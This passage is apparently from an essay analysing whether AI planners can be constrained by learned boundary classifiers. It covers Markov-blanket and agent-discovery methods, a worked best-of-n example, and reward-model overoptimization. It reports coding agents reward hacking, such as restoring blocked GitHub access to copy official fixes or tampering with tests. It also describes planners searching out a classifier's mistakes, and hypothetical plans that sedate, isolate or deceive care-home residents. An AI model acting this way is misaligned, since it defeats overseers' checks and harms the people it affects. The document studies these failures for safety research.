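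Beck and Ramstead run the procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the highest "evidence lower bound", a score that goes up when the model fits the data better and down when it becomes more complex. The penalty for complexity matters because almost any collection of elements has some Markov blanket, and they want the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

The algorithm was tested on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. The algorithm usually labels the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they are on, and the stationary balls as the environment. The boundary consists of balls at the instant of collision, so most of the time it contains no balls. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is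 the environment. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm labels the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and the object disappears when the flame goes out. Some runs instead labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but they had lower scores. In a simulated cell made of particles, the model could use up to 11 objects and used five, including two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus.

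The last system was the Lorenz attractor, a set of chaotic equations that describe a single point moving around two loops. The algorithm labels the point as "object" near one loop and "environment" near the other. An object in this sense need not have an inside that anyone would want to protect, so a safety system would need some other way to tell people from flames and equations.

Beck and Ramstead judge all these results by whether they agree with human intuition and give no accuracy figure. They probably could not give one, since it would need a correct answer and the cradle already has two reasonable ones. They also warn that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear rule treats everything nonlinear as noise, and without fresh measurements the labels soon drift towards equal probabilities. This is a serious limitation for a boundary classifier, which has to judge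 plans before anyone carries them out.

The fitted model cannot detect violations directly, either. It rules out direct influence from environment to interior, so it contains no infiltration even when the recording does. If a needle goes through someone's skin, the model has to relabel the surrounding tissue, treat the effect as noise or fit the data worse. An infiltration score would need a separate estimate that uses the model's labels.

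### Finding agents by intervention

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a stopper that a plumber chose, and a recording of the water flow would look the same in both cases. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different consequences. This definition separates the two cases because if the pipe were wider, the plumber would choose a bigger stopper, while the rock would stay the same.

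The paper's simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

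Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second variable, its mechanism, which describes the rule that sets it. The mechanism of the mouse's position includes the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. The experimenter changes a mechanism and keeps the change in place over many trials, so that an agent can adapt to it. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It holds everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair gives a graph of what affects what.
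2. It checks why a mechanism responds by cutting variables off from their effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to an end.
3. It classifies a variable as a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of something further on, and classifies that something as a goal. Decisions and goals that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

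Kenton and colleagues prove that the result is correct under five demanding assumptions, and illustrate it with worked examples rather than experiments on real systems. The assumptions require agents to respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter to be able to set any mechanism to any rule. One assumption also excludes agents that share a goal. When a robot helps a human and both want the same outcome, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This would be a bad mistake when protecting boundaries, because anything the robot did to the human would count as internal to that agent.

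The algorithm finds decisions and goals, so getting from those to a boundary would take another step. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal discovery to find the blankets of the people an AI system should respect. Its author once asked a member of the research group whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly".

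Such experiments on people would also raise an ethical problem. To find out whether a patient's refusals are decisions, an experimenter would have to change their consequences, for example by ignoring the refusals for a month, which would itself violate her boundary. A simulation avoids this, but its patients respond only in the ways that its builders thought of.

### Newer methods and their accuracy

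Few of the studies from 2025 and 2026 report how often their algorithms find the right boundary. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, gives no accuracy figure. The method groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, up to a small tolerance. In simulations, agents that shared resources soon merged into one. Identical solar panels in different places would also count as a single agent, because they respond to the sun in the same way. The method also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed.

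*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses one trained agent as a template for recognizing another. The system observed a 15 × 15 grid in which one agent headed for a goal and a decoy moved at random. It learned to imitate the agent and came close to the agent's performance, which it could hardly have done by copying the decoy. This is indirect evidence that the system detected the agent, based on five runs with a single decoy.

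The clearest figures come from *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026). Its boundary encloses the variables that a simulated robot can affect by its own actions, and doesn't protect anyone. The method makes the robot act at random for a while and compares how each variable moves then with how it moves under ordinary behaviour. In 11 of the 12 settings tested, which had up to 100 irrelevant variables, robots that learned from the selected variables did as well as robots given exactly the right ones. On a walking task, the method's selection had an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it selected every relevant variable and no others.

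Liu and colleagues also explain why correlations can mislead. Suppose a hidden cause C drives both the robot's action a and an irrelevant variable d, and the action has a real but noisy effect on a state s:

a = C + small noise, d = C + small noise, next s = a + large noise

If C and the large noise have variance 1 and each small noise has variance 0.01, d shares about 2.0 nats of information with the action, and s only about 0.35. An algorithm that ranks variables by shared information will therefore rank d above s, even though the robot cannot affect d. Random actions break the link between C and a, and then only s responds to the action. In the hardest version of a running task, robots scored 33 on average with variables selected by shared information, and 436 with the randomized method.

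Even an obvious physical boundary may fail to be a Markov blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical system whose spots grow, divide, compete and die, rather like cells. The inside of a spot and a ring just outside it shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on a perfect blanket would reduce this to zero. Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the boundary instead raised it to 0.130 nats, and conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary lowered it only to 0.061.

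The increase happens because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Once an observer knows the difference, learning the concentration on one side also gives information about the other. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond the band, although Pearson points out that any short-range field would do the same. These figures compare the two sides at a single moment, so they don't apply directly to infiltration, which concerns the next moment. But infiltration also conditions on boundary variables, and a poor choice of them could presumably distort it just as badly.

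### The histories behind a score

Each of these results holds for a particular collection of histories. Beck and Ramstead, Zarncke and Pearson all use recordings of undisturbed simulations, so their labels and scores reflect what usually happened. Kenton and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use histories in which an experimenter forced certain changes, so their results also cover what happens under those changes.

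A planner that searches for plans with acceptable scores will produce different histories. Suppose that an outside event happens to a patient on any given day with probability ε, and that it changes one thing inside the patient that nothing else changes. Knowing whether the event happened removes all uncertainty about that thing, so the day's infiltration is

I = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

If a hospital injects a sedated patient by mistake once in a million days, I is about 0.000015 nats, and no realistic recording would reveal it. If a planner has half the patients injected, I rises to 0.69 nats, so the score from the old data is too low by a factor of more than 40,000.

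Recalculating the score on new data doesn't always help. If the planner has every patient injected, ε is 1 and I falls to zero. Critch's formula measures how much variation enters from outside, and an injection given to every patient doesn't vary. An observer who knows the planner's policy can already predict the injection, so seeing it provides no new information. An experimenter could still detect the injection's effect by withholding it from some patients.

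### Three constructed violations

The next three accepted violations are hypothetical. All three concern a care home whose planner must reduce infections among residents. The planner may carry out any plan whose average infiltration score over a year stays below a threshold.

One plan is to isolate a resident by having staff sedate him at night and move him to a sealed room with filtered air, constant light and no visitors. The move violates his boundary, but his score still improves, because one night hardly affects a yearly average and fewer viruses reach him for the rest of the year. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, proposes a graded measure of blanket strength whose top value means that the inside and outside don't interact at all. A planner rewarded for strong blankets in this sense would have a reason to put people in solitary confinement.

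A causal test for infiltration would accept the sealed room too, because hardly anything an experimenter changed outside would reach him. The test from *Discovering Agents* could catch the violation if somebody ran it before and after the move. His choices used to affect what happened to him, but in the room they affect almost nothing, so the test would stop classifying them as decisions. If somebody ran it only afterwards, it would find no agent in the room and would miss the violation.

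The planner could also shift the detected boundary. Suppose the home adds a sedative to a resident's food so that she mixes less with other people, and gives it on the same timetable as the lights and heating. After some months, her alertness and her blood level of the drug follow the building's timetable so closely that the simplest model labels both as environment. A larger dose then changes only things outside the detected boundary, so her score stays low. An experiment that varied the dose would show its effect on her alertness, but it would catch the violation only if somebody had already listed alertness as part of her, because measuring effects doesn't determine which things are part of her. People could fix the list before the planner starts, but a fixed list would work badly when a person really changes, for example by getting a pacemaker.

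The third plan uses only words. Residents who stay in their rooms catch fewer infections, so the planner tries to keep one resident in her room by falsely telling her that her family has cancelled a visit. She hears the lie as she would any other message, but it bypasses her choice because she is deciding about a situation that doesn't exist. The infiltration formula doesn't count any of this. An experiment on the resident would show that messages affect her, but honest messages also affect her.

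A more useful experiment would change how residents react to messages and check whether the planner sends different ones. Kenton and colleagues apply this idea to a recommender system that chooses content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had judged the system safe because it seemed to have no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if designers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how content affects opinions also changes the model, which changes what the system chooses. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system is then influencing the user in a goal-directed way. The experiment on the planner has to include its training, because a planner that has stopped learning won't adapt to the residents' new reactions.

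This test would probably catch the false message. It would also flag a program that rewrites medical explanations until patients understand them, since that program adapts to its readers too. Someone would still have to decide which kinds of influence are manipulation.

### Agents that move

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets are the wrong mathematical object for anything that moves. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper that may hop either way, depending on what it senses. The model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. A blanket that surrounds both possible landing places includes empty air, while one that surrounds only the regions where the grasshopper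 is certain to be no longer contains the grasshopper after it hops.

In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries»*, a reader replied that Demski's argument works only against a narrow kind of blanket, a set of nodes in a given network. A blanket can consist of any random variables that make the inside and outside independent. "The temperature at the grasshopper's surface, wherever that is" is a valid random variable, although it depends on different regions at different times. Demski later withdrew the argument because it relied on an unnecessary assumption that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

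He did see a drawback to giving up that assumption. Critch's definition needs inputs and outputs, which are causal ideas. If the boundary variables are arbitrary functions of the whole physical state, it is no longer clear what it means for one of them to carry an influence inward. One suggestion is to build a high-level causal model and require that interventions in it match interventions in the physical one. Another reader asked how an AI system would locate the grasshopper's properties. Beck and Ramstead's moving labels are one answer, and they can follow a flame along a fuse. But the labels are estimates, so the system has to track the agent before it can judge anything, and the sedative example exploits this tracking step.

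### Whether boundaries exist outside the model

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) makes a more basic objection. It criticizes the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which treats anything with a Markov blanket as if it were drawing inferences about its surroundings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models. As Pearson summarizes the objection, Friston's followers confuse this statistical property with a physical boundary that limits how influence flows. A blanket in a model doesn't by itself show that the world has a boundary there, and a modeller who chooses other variables will get a different blanket.

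Beck and Ramstead believe that moving blankets answer many criticisms of the free energy principle, but they accept that blankets alone don't determine which things are objects, so they add a preference for simple descriptions to settle it. They also say that their labels have no special metaphysical status and are only useful for prediction and compression. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, also adds requirements about what an object must do. These requirements can change which boundary the algorithm finds, and they alone determine it when the data are completely uninformative. This is convenient for designing cups, but in a safety system it would let whoever wrote the requirements decide where a person's boundary lies.

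A hopeful reply to both objections is that boundaries may be what John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, calls a natural abstraction. Distant parts of the world usually depend on only a few facts about a system, so any learner that predicts well should pick out roughly the same facts. Beck and Ramstead give the example of a proton. It contains many smaller particles, but someone who knows that it is a proton can predict how it will interact without thinking about them. Organisms might be an even better example, because they actively maintain their boundaries. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, argues that selection favours systems with causal power, and that Markov blankets form naturally at the scale where this power is greatest. If so, the concept of a boundary belongs to a model but isn't arbitrary, and a classifier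 might learn it from few examples.

The cradle gives this hope mixed support. The algorithm's two most common solutions match the two ways people tend to see the toy, but that is two solutions rather than one. People don't fully agree about organisms, either. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* recalls a discussion in which the biologist Michael Levin seemed to define an organism's boundary by a shared electromagnetic field, and the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup by a shared metabolism. The two definitions would presumably give the same boundary for an ordinary dog, but might give different ones for a fetus.

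A strong search is more likely to end in unusual cases like the fetus than in ordinary ones like the dog, because it looks for high-scoring plans of any kind. Learners could therefore agree on nearly every ordinary case and still accept violations in the unusual ones. Go programs can help test this possibility, using the concept of a safe group of stones. Even if all learners agreed on where a patient's skin is, they would still need information about which needles she had consented to.

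## A worked example: how selection brings out a rare error

A boundary classifier might be wrong about only a tiny share of the plans it accepts. Whether these mistakes matter depends on how hard the planner searches and how much it gains from a violation. A small numerical example can show the size of both effects. It also tests an older argument about what happens when people forbid a planner's top-ranked plans one at a time.

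### Forbidding one plan at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, developed the argument on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI system with the goal of making people happy, which starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so the best remaining plan uses cocaine. When they penalize every known drug, the system plans to invent a new one. When they penalize forcing drugs on people by any means, it plans advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Plans similar to a forbidden one usually score well for the same reason it did, so the search tends to settle on the most similar plan that nobody has forbidden.

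This requires a planner that searches for whatever achieves its goal, a world too complicated for anyone to list every plan similar to a forbidden one, and people who can't define exactly what they want. A hospital is complicated enough, whereas in noughts and crosses anyone who forbids the centre square can check the other eight.

The next plan is often strange as well as similar. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the highest-scoring solution is usually extreme, because maximizing one thing pushes everything the objective leaves out to extreme values. For example, a machine told to fill a cauldron may flood the workshop, since more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. If people forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it may build other machines to carry the water.

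In the comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this. But he doubted that sensible people would build a system that maximizes one thing minus an improvised penalty, because the design looked doomed to him. A planner that maximizes vaccinations subject to a boundary classifier is worryingly similar to that design.

Coding agents have since behaved much as Yudkowsky predicted. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, trained an agent to fix bugs in real software projects and rewarded it when its fix passed the tests. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed each project's links to GitHub, where the agent could have looked up the official fix. Later in training, the agent learned to restore the links or download the project's history with other commands. The team then blocked every command that combined a project's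 web address with a tool for network access, and a manual inspection showed that the cheating had effectively stopped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists further cases in which agents looked for another way to cheat after developers closed one.

Later, in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) kept a list of shortcuts and penalized the agent for using them. Between training rounds, a reviewing model inspected new attempts and added any recurring shortcut to the list. When the agent trained without this monitor, 28.6% of attempts passed the tests by a listed shortcut, and 0.6% did when it trained with the monitor. Both figures come from the monitor itself, so they leave out any shortcut it failed to recognize.

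A system could also learn what many prohibitions have in common. Someone told not to vaccinate patients who are asleep, drunk or delirious will probably guess that she shouldn't vaccinate patients under hypnosis either. Training a boundary classifier works the same way, but with labelled violations instead of prohibitions. According to Arbital, probably no set of human examples could cover everything people mean, but suppose the training goes very well and the classifier misses almost nothing.

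### One violation in 100,000

Suppose one in every 100,000 accepted plans is a violation (the base rate, p). The planner draws n accepted plans at random and carries out the one with the highest payoff, which is best-of-n selection on the task objective. Payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for safe plans and 4 for violations. An average violation therefore has a higher payoff than all but about 3 in 100,000 safe plans.

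A given plan wins as a violation if it is one, has some payoff x, and the other n − 1 plans all pay less than x. Adding this up over the n plans and over every possible x gives

P(a violation wins) = n · p · ∫ φ(x − 4) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is the corresponding cumulative probability, and F(x) = (1 − p)·Φ(x) + p·Φ(x − 4) is the share of accepted plans that pay less than x. Evaluating the integral takes a computer, but rough arithmetic comes close. For n = 250,000:

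1. The planner draws 250,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.5 violations on average.
2. The best of the safe plans pays about 4.6.
3. A violation pays more than 4.6 with probability 1 − Φ(0.6), or about 0.27.
4. On average, then, 2.5 × 0.27 ≈ 0.69 violations beat the best safe plan.
5. The chance that at least one does is about 1 − e^(−0.69), or 50%.

The full integral gives these results:

| Plans compared (n) | Average number of violations among them | Average payoff of the best safe plan | Chance that a violation wins |
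|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.76% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.4 | 30% |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 84% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but a planner that compares a million plans carries out a violation about five times in six.

The reason is that violations are much more common among the best-paying plans than among accepted plans in general. At payoff x, the ratio of violations to safe plans is

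p · φ(x − 4)/φ(x) = p · e^(4x − 8)

or 1 in 100,000 at a payoff of 2, about 3 in 100 at 4, and 89 to 1 at 6. A larger n pushes the winning payoff upwards, into the range where most accepted plans are violations.

### Payoff, error rate and strength of search

If violations have the same payoff distribution as safe plans, the winner is no more likely to be a violation than a plan drawn at random, so the chance stays at exactly 1 in 100,000 for every n. If violations have a mean payoff of 2 instead of 4, one wins less than 3% of the time at n = 1,000,000.

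But the search can still favor violations when they are no better on average. Suppose violations also have mean 0 but a standard deviation of 2, because some work very well and others fail badly. The search then selects a violation about 8% of the time at n = 1,000,000, since it discards the failures. So finding that coercive plans do no better on average than voluntary ones doesn't show that a planner has no reason to choose them.

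With real agents, too, some kinds of cheating succeed more often than others. In *The Verification Horizon*, about 60% of all attempts passed the tests. The pass rate was 72% when the agent retrieved a published solution and 47% when it tampered with the tests. If a developer kept only the passing attempts, the share with a retrieved solution would rise from 4.3% to 5.2%, and the share with tampering would fall from 3.7% to 2.9%. Some of the gap may arise because agents tamper only when a task is already going badly, but keeping only the passing attempts would change the shares in the same way whatever the cause.

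A better classifier helps, but a stronger search can cancel the improvement. If p falls tenfold, to 1 in a million, the chance that a violation wins at n = 1,000,000 drops from 84% to 18%. That chance reaches 50% at about 6 million plans, 24 times as many as at the original p. The search has to grow more than tenfold because a larger search also finds better safe plans, which a violation has to outscore.

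Developers can estimate the error rate by testing and can limit the search, at least in principle, but the gain from a violation depends mostly on the task.

### A limit of n times the base rate

One limit holds whatever the payoffs are. A violation can win only if the planner draws at least one, so

P(a violation wins) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

At n = 1,000 the limit is 1%, not far above the actual 0.76%. At n = 250,000 the limit is 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

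The same limit applies to each plan. According to a formula from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n picks a plan with probability aⁿ − bⁿ, where a is the share of plans that score no higher than it does and b is the share that score strictly lower. The plan's ordinary probability is a − b. Since aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n(a − b), selection makes a plan at most n times as likely as before. Quantilization, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, sets such a cap deliberately by choosing at random among good plans instead of taking the best one.

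Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a related result for reward models, which score outputs on a scale. If ε² is the average squared error on ordinary outputs, errors can worsen the optimizer's result by up to roughly √(n·ε²), and they constructed cases where the loss is about that large. The loss comes from improbable outputs that the optimizer draws only when n is large, as in the numerical example. For a classifier whose every mistake counts as 1, ε² equals p, and the expression becomes √(n·p). The limit n·p is tighter whenever it is below 1, but their result also covers errors of different sizes.

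Under this limit, keeping the chance of a violation below 1% at n = 1,000,000 without knowing anything about payoffs would require a base rate of at most 1 in 100 million. If people check N random accepted plans, they miss every violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Bringing this down to 5% takes about 3/p plans, or 300 million, which is far too many to check by hand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for language models that needs less testing. It extrapolates from the ten most worrying results of a modest test to much larger numbers of queries, though the test may be too small to reveal how the extremes behave.

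Checking the plans that win the search is much more efficient. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes AI-written programs that simulate games. Random play hardly ever triggers some rules, so a program can get one of them wrong and still pass random checks. Skilled players often reach positions where that rule matters, so testing on skilled play exposes the error much sooner. Likewise, 84% of the winning plans at n = 1,000,000 are violations, so checking ten winners would almost certainly find one. The checkers must be able to recognize violations that the classifier missed, which might be hard when the evidence is a line deep in an admission form.

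The effective n can also be much larger than the number of plans anyone draws at once. Suppose developers train a planner to imitate the best of ten of its own plans, then repeat the process with the new planner. If each round of training reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-100 and six rounds to best-of-1,000,000, even though each selection is among only ten plans.

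### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

So far, the planner has selected plans only by payoff. It ends up with a violation because violations have high payoffs, and the limit n·p holds because the planner draws from ordinary accepted plans. A planner that searches for the classifier's mistakes draws from a different distribution, so the base rate among ordinary accepted plans gives no protection.

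Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed plans is a violation and the classifier wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 violations. About 1 in 100,000 accepted plans is then a violation, as before. A planner that takes the best of 1,000 accepted plans carries out a violation 0.76% of the time. But if the planner proposes only violations, and the classifier's errors are independent, the planner has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted in 1,000 attempts. It doesn't need access to the classifier's weights to do this, only to identify which kinds of plan score well and keep trying.

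Knowing the weights helps a great deal more. One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained to tell two spheres apart computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z's are a point's coordinates, suitably rotated. A negative result means the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. Wrong α's usually cancel out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ for the version with a million training examples, so a million random points would contain an error with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴. But if a single α is 1.2, anyone who can read it can choose a point on the inner sphere whose whole length lies in that direction. The result is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is positive and therefore wrong.

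Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model's error rate limits how far a typical point on the sphere can be from the nearest error, so the nearby errors they found are not specific to one network. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.19. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews similar results for other data with many dimensions. If the same holds for descriptions of plans, a planner could start from a lucrative violation that the classifier rejects and change small details until the classifier accepts it.

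The gap between random testing and targeted search isn't always this large. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) compares the two on a simulated neural network that computes with waves on slightly imperfect hardware. In one setting, the average error was 1.9%, the worst of 200 random devices had an error of 2.7%, and a targeted search found a device with 4.0%. An engineer could allow for that difference with a safety margin, but no ordinary margin would cover the gap between a 10⁻²⁰ chance of error and an error that anyone with the weights can write down.

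Conversely, a successful attack shows little about the base rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. A classifier that a determined attacker can easily fool may still be safe enough for a planner that compares a thousand ordinary plans.

Real planners often fall between selection and targeted search. Nobody told Qwen's coding agent to look for gaps in the blocked commands, but training rewarded attempts that happened to find one, so later attempts used such gaps more often. A planner that learns from the classifier's outputs could shift gradually from selection to targeted search in the same way.

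### Tails, ceilings and shared mistakes

The 84% depends on payoffs being normally distributed, which makes very high payoffs quickly become rare. Exponential distributions have thicker tails. If safe payoffs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and violations follow the same distribution shifted up by 4, the ratio of violations to safe plans is e⁴ ≈ 55 times the base rate at every payoff above 4. As the planner compares more plans, the chance that a violation wins then levels off at about 1 in 1,800.

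A ceiling on safe payoffs has the opposite effect. Suppose 15% of patients would refuse a vaccine, so no plan that respects their choice can vaccinate more than 85%. Any accepted violation that vaccinates more than 85% beats every safe plan, and the chance that one wins approaches 1 as n grows. The hospital probably resembles this case more than the exponential one, because consent limits only what safe plans can achieve.

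The example also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often at every payoff. This is probably too optimistic because of extremal Goodhart, since a plan with a far higher payoff than usual is likely to be unusual in other ways too.

Finally, the example treats every accepted plan as an independent draw with the same small chance of being a violation, but real mistakes tend to share a cause. Suppose nine classifiers in ten never accept a violation, while 1 in 10,000 of the plans accepted by the tenth is a violation. The average base rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the overall chance that the planner chooses a violation can't exceed 10%, because only one classifier in ten accepts any. With that classifier, a planner that compares a million plans will almost always choose a violation. If every hospital in a country used a copy of the same classifier, either all of them would be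 safe or nearly all would be carrying out violations.

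## Reward models: measured overoptimization

The 84% in the worked example depends on an invented error rate and invented payoffs. For reward models, researchers have measured how reliable a learned judge remains as the search against it gets stronger. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then select answers with high scores, or train the language model to produce them. The score is a proxy for what people prefer, which is the gold standard.

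Measuring the gold standard at every stage of a search would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

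### The rise and fall of the gold score

As the search got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, but scored an answer about a tornado highest among a hundred. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

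Scores for a single question jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gain in gold score, R, is

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures the benefit of optimizing and β the damage from the proxy's errors. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimizer.

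The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The divergence there is α²/(4β²) nats, and the gain is α²/(4β), half of what the α term alone would give. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. The gain falls to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is 25 nats. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to get there, so with these coefficients it could lose some of its gain but would be unlikely to end up worse than it started.

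The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd. It disappears at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start, or 7.4 times as many nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats and the gain is gone at about 148. Reinforcement learning can travel that far, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it makes the slope infinite.)

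Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted afterwards. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which keep rising after the gold scores peak. A developer who sees only the proxy scores therefore has no obvious sign that the answers have started to get worse.

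### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. Both coefficients changed smoothly with parameter count, except in reinforcement learning, where α stayed nearly constant and the improvement came entirely from a smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which a strong search reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

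More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing for their scores achieved little. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the proxies lacked information that more training on the same comparisons could not supply.

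Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that overoptimization did not start noticeably sooner in the larger one. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with.

This is weak reassurance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the finding rests on only two model sizes. It also cites other experiments in which more capable agents often exploited a misspecified reward, ending with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker agents. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

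### How much search a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory assumes that the gold rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The proof limits the gain in two ways:

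1. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns μ on average. By a standard inequality, moving K nats away from it can add at most K/t + tσ²/2, whatever positive number t is. The lowest such limit, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one earns μ on average. Any gain must come from the compared answers, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The best of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

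Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gives their complete ranking, and choosing the top relevant answer then comes within a factor of about √2 of that limit when M and K are large.

Divergence beyond about log M nats therefore brings no further benefit, and this limit grows very slowly with data. If every answer is relevant, and ignoring small constants, 1,000 comparisons support 6.9 nats. Supporting twice as much, 13.8 nats, takes a million comparisons, because log(M²) = 2 log M. The gain rises by only 41%, since it grows as the square root of the divergence. Doubling the original gain would take 27.6 nats and a trillion comparisons.

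For best-of-n, which uses about log n − 1 nats, this means a dataset supports searching through very roughly as many answers as it has comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and had it choose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They then recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't clearly show whether the square root is needed. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. Randomly changing a third of the labels made the fit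 slightly looser but didn't change the curve's shape.

The experiment tests the role of K less well. Best-of-8,192 uses only 8 nats, while log 300,000 is 12.6. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the search budget should therefore have limited the best-trained proxies. But their peaks kept rising with more data, presumably because each comparison was informative about only a small share of the new prompts.

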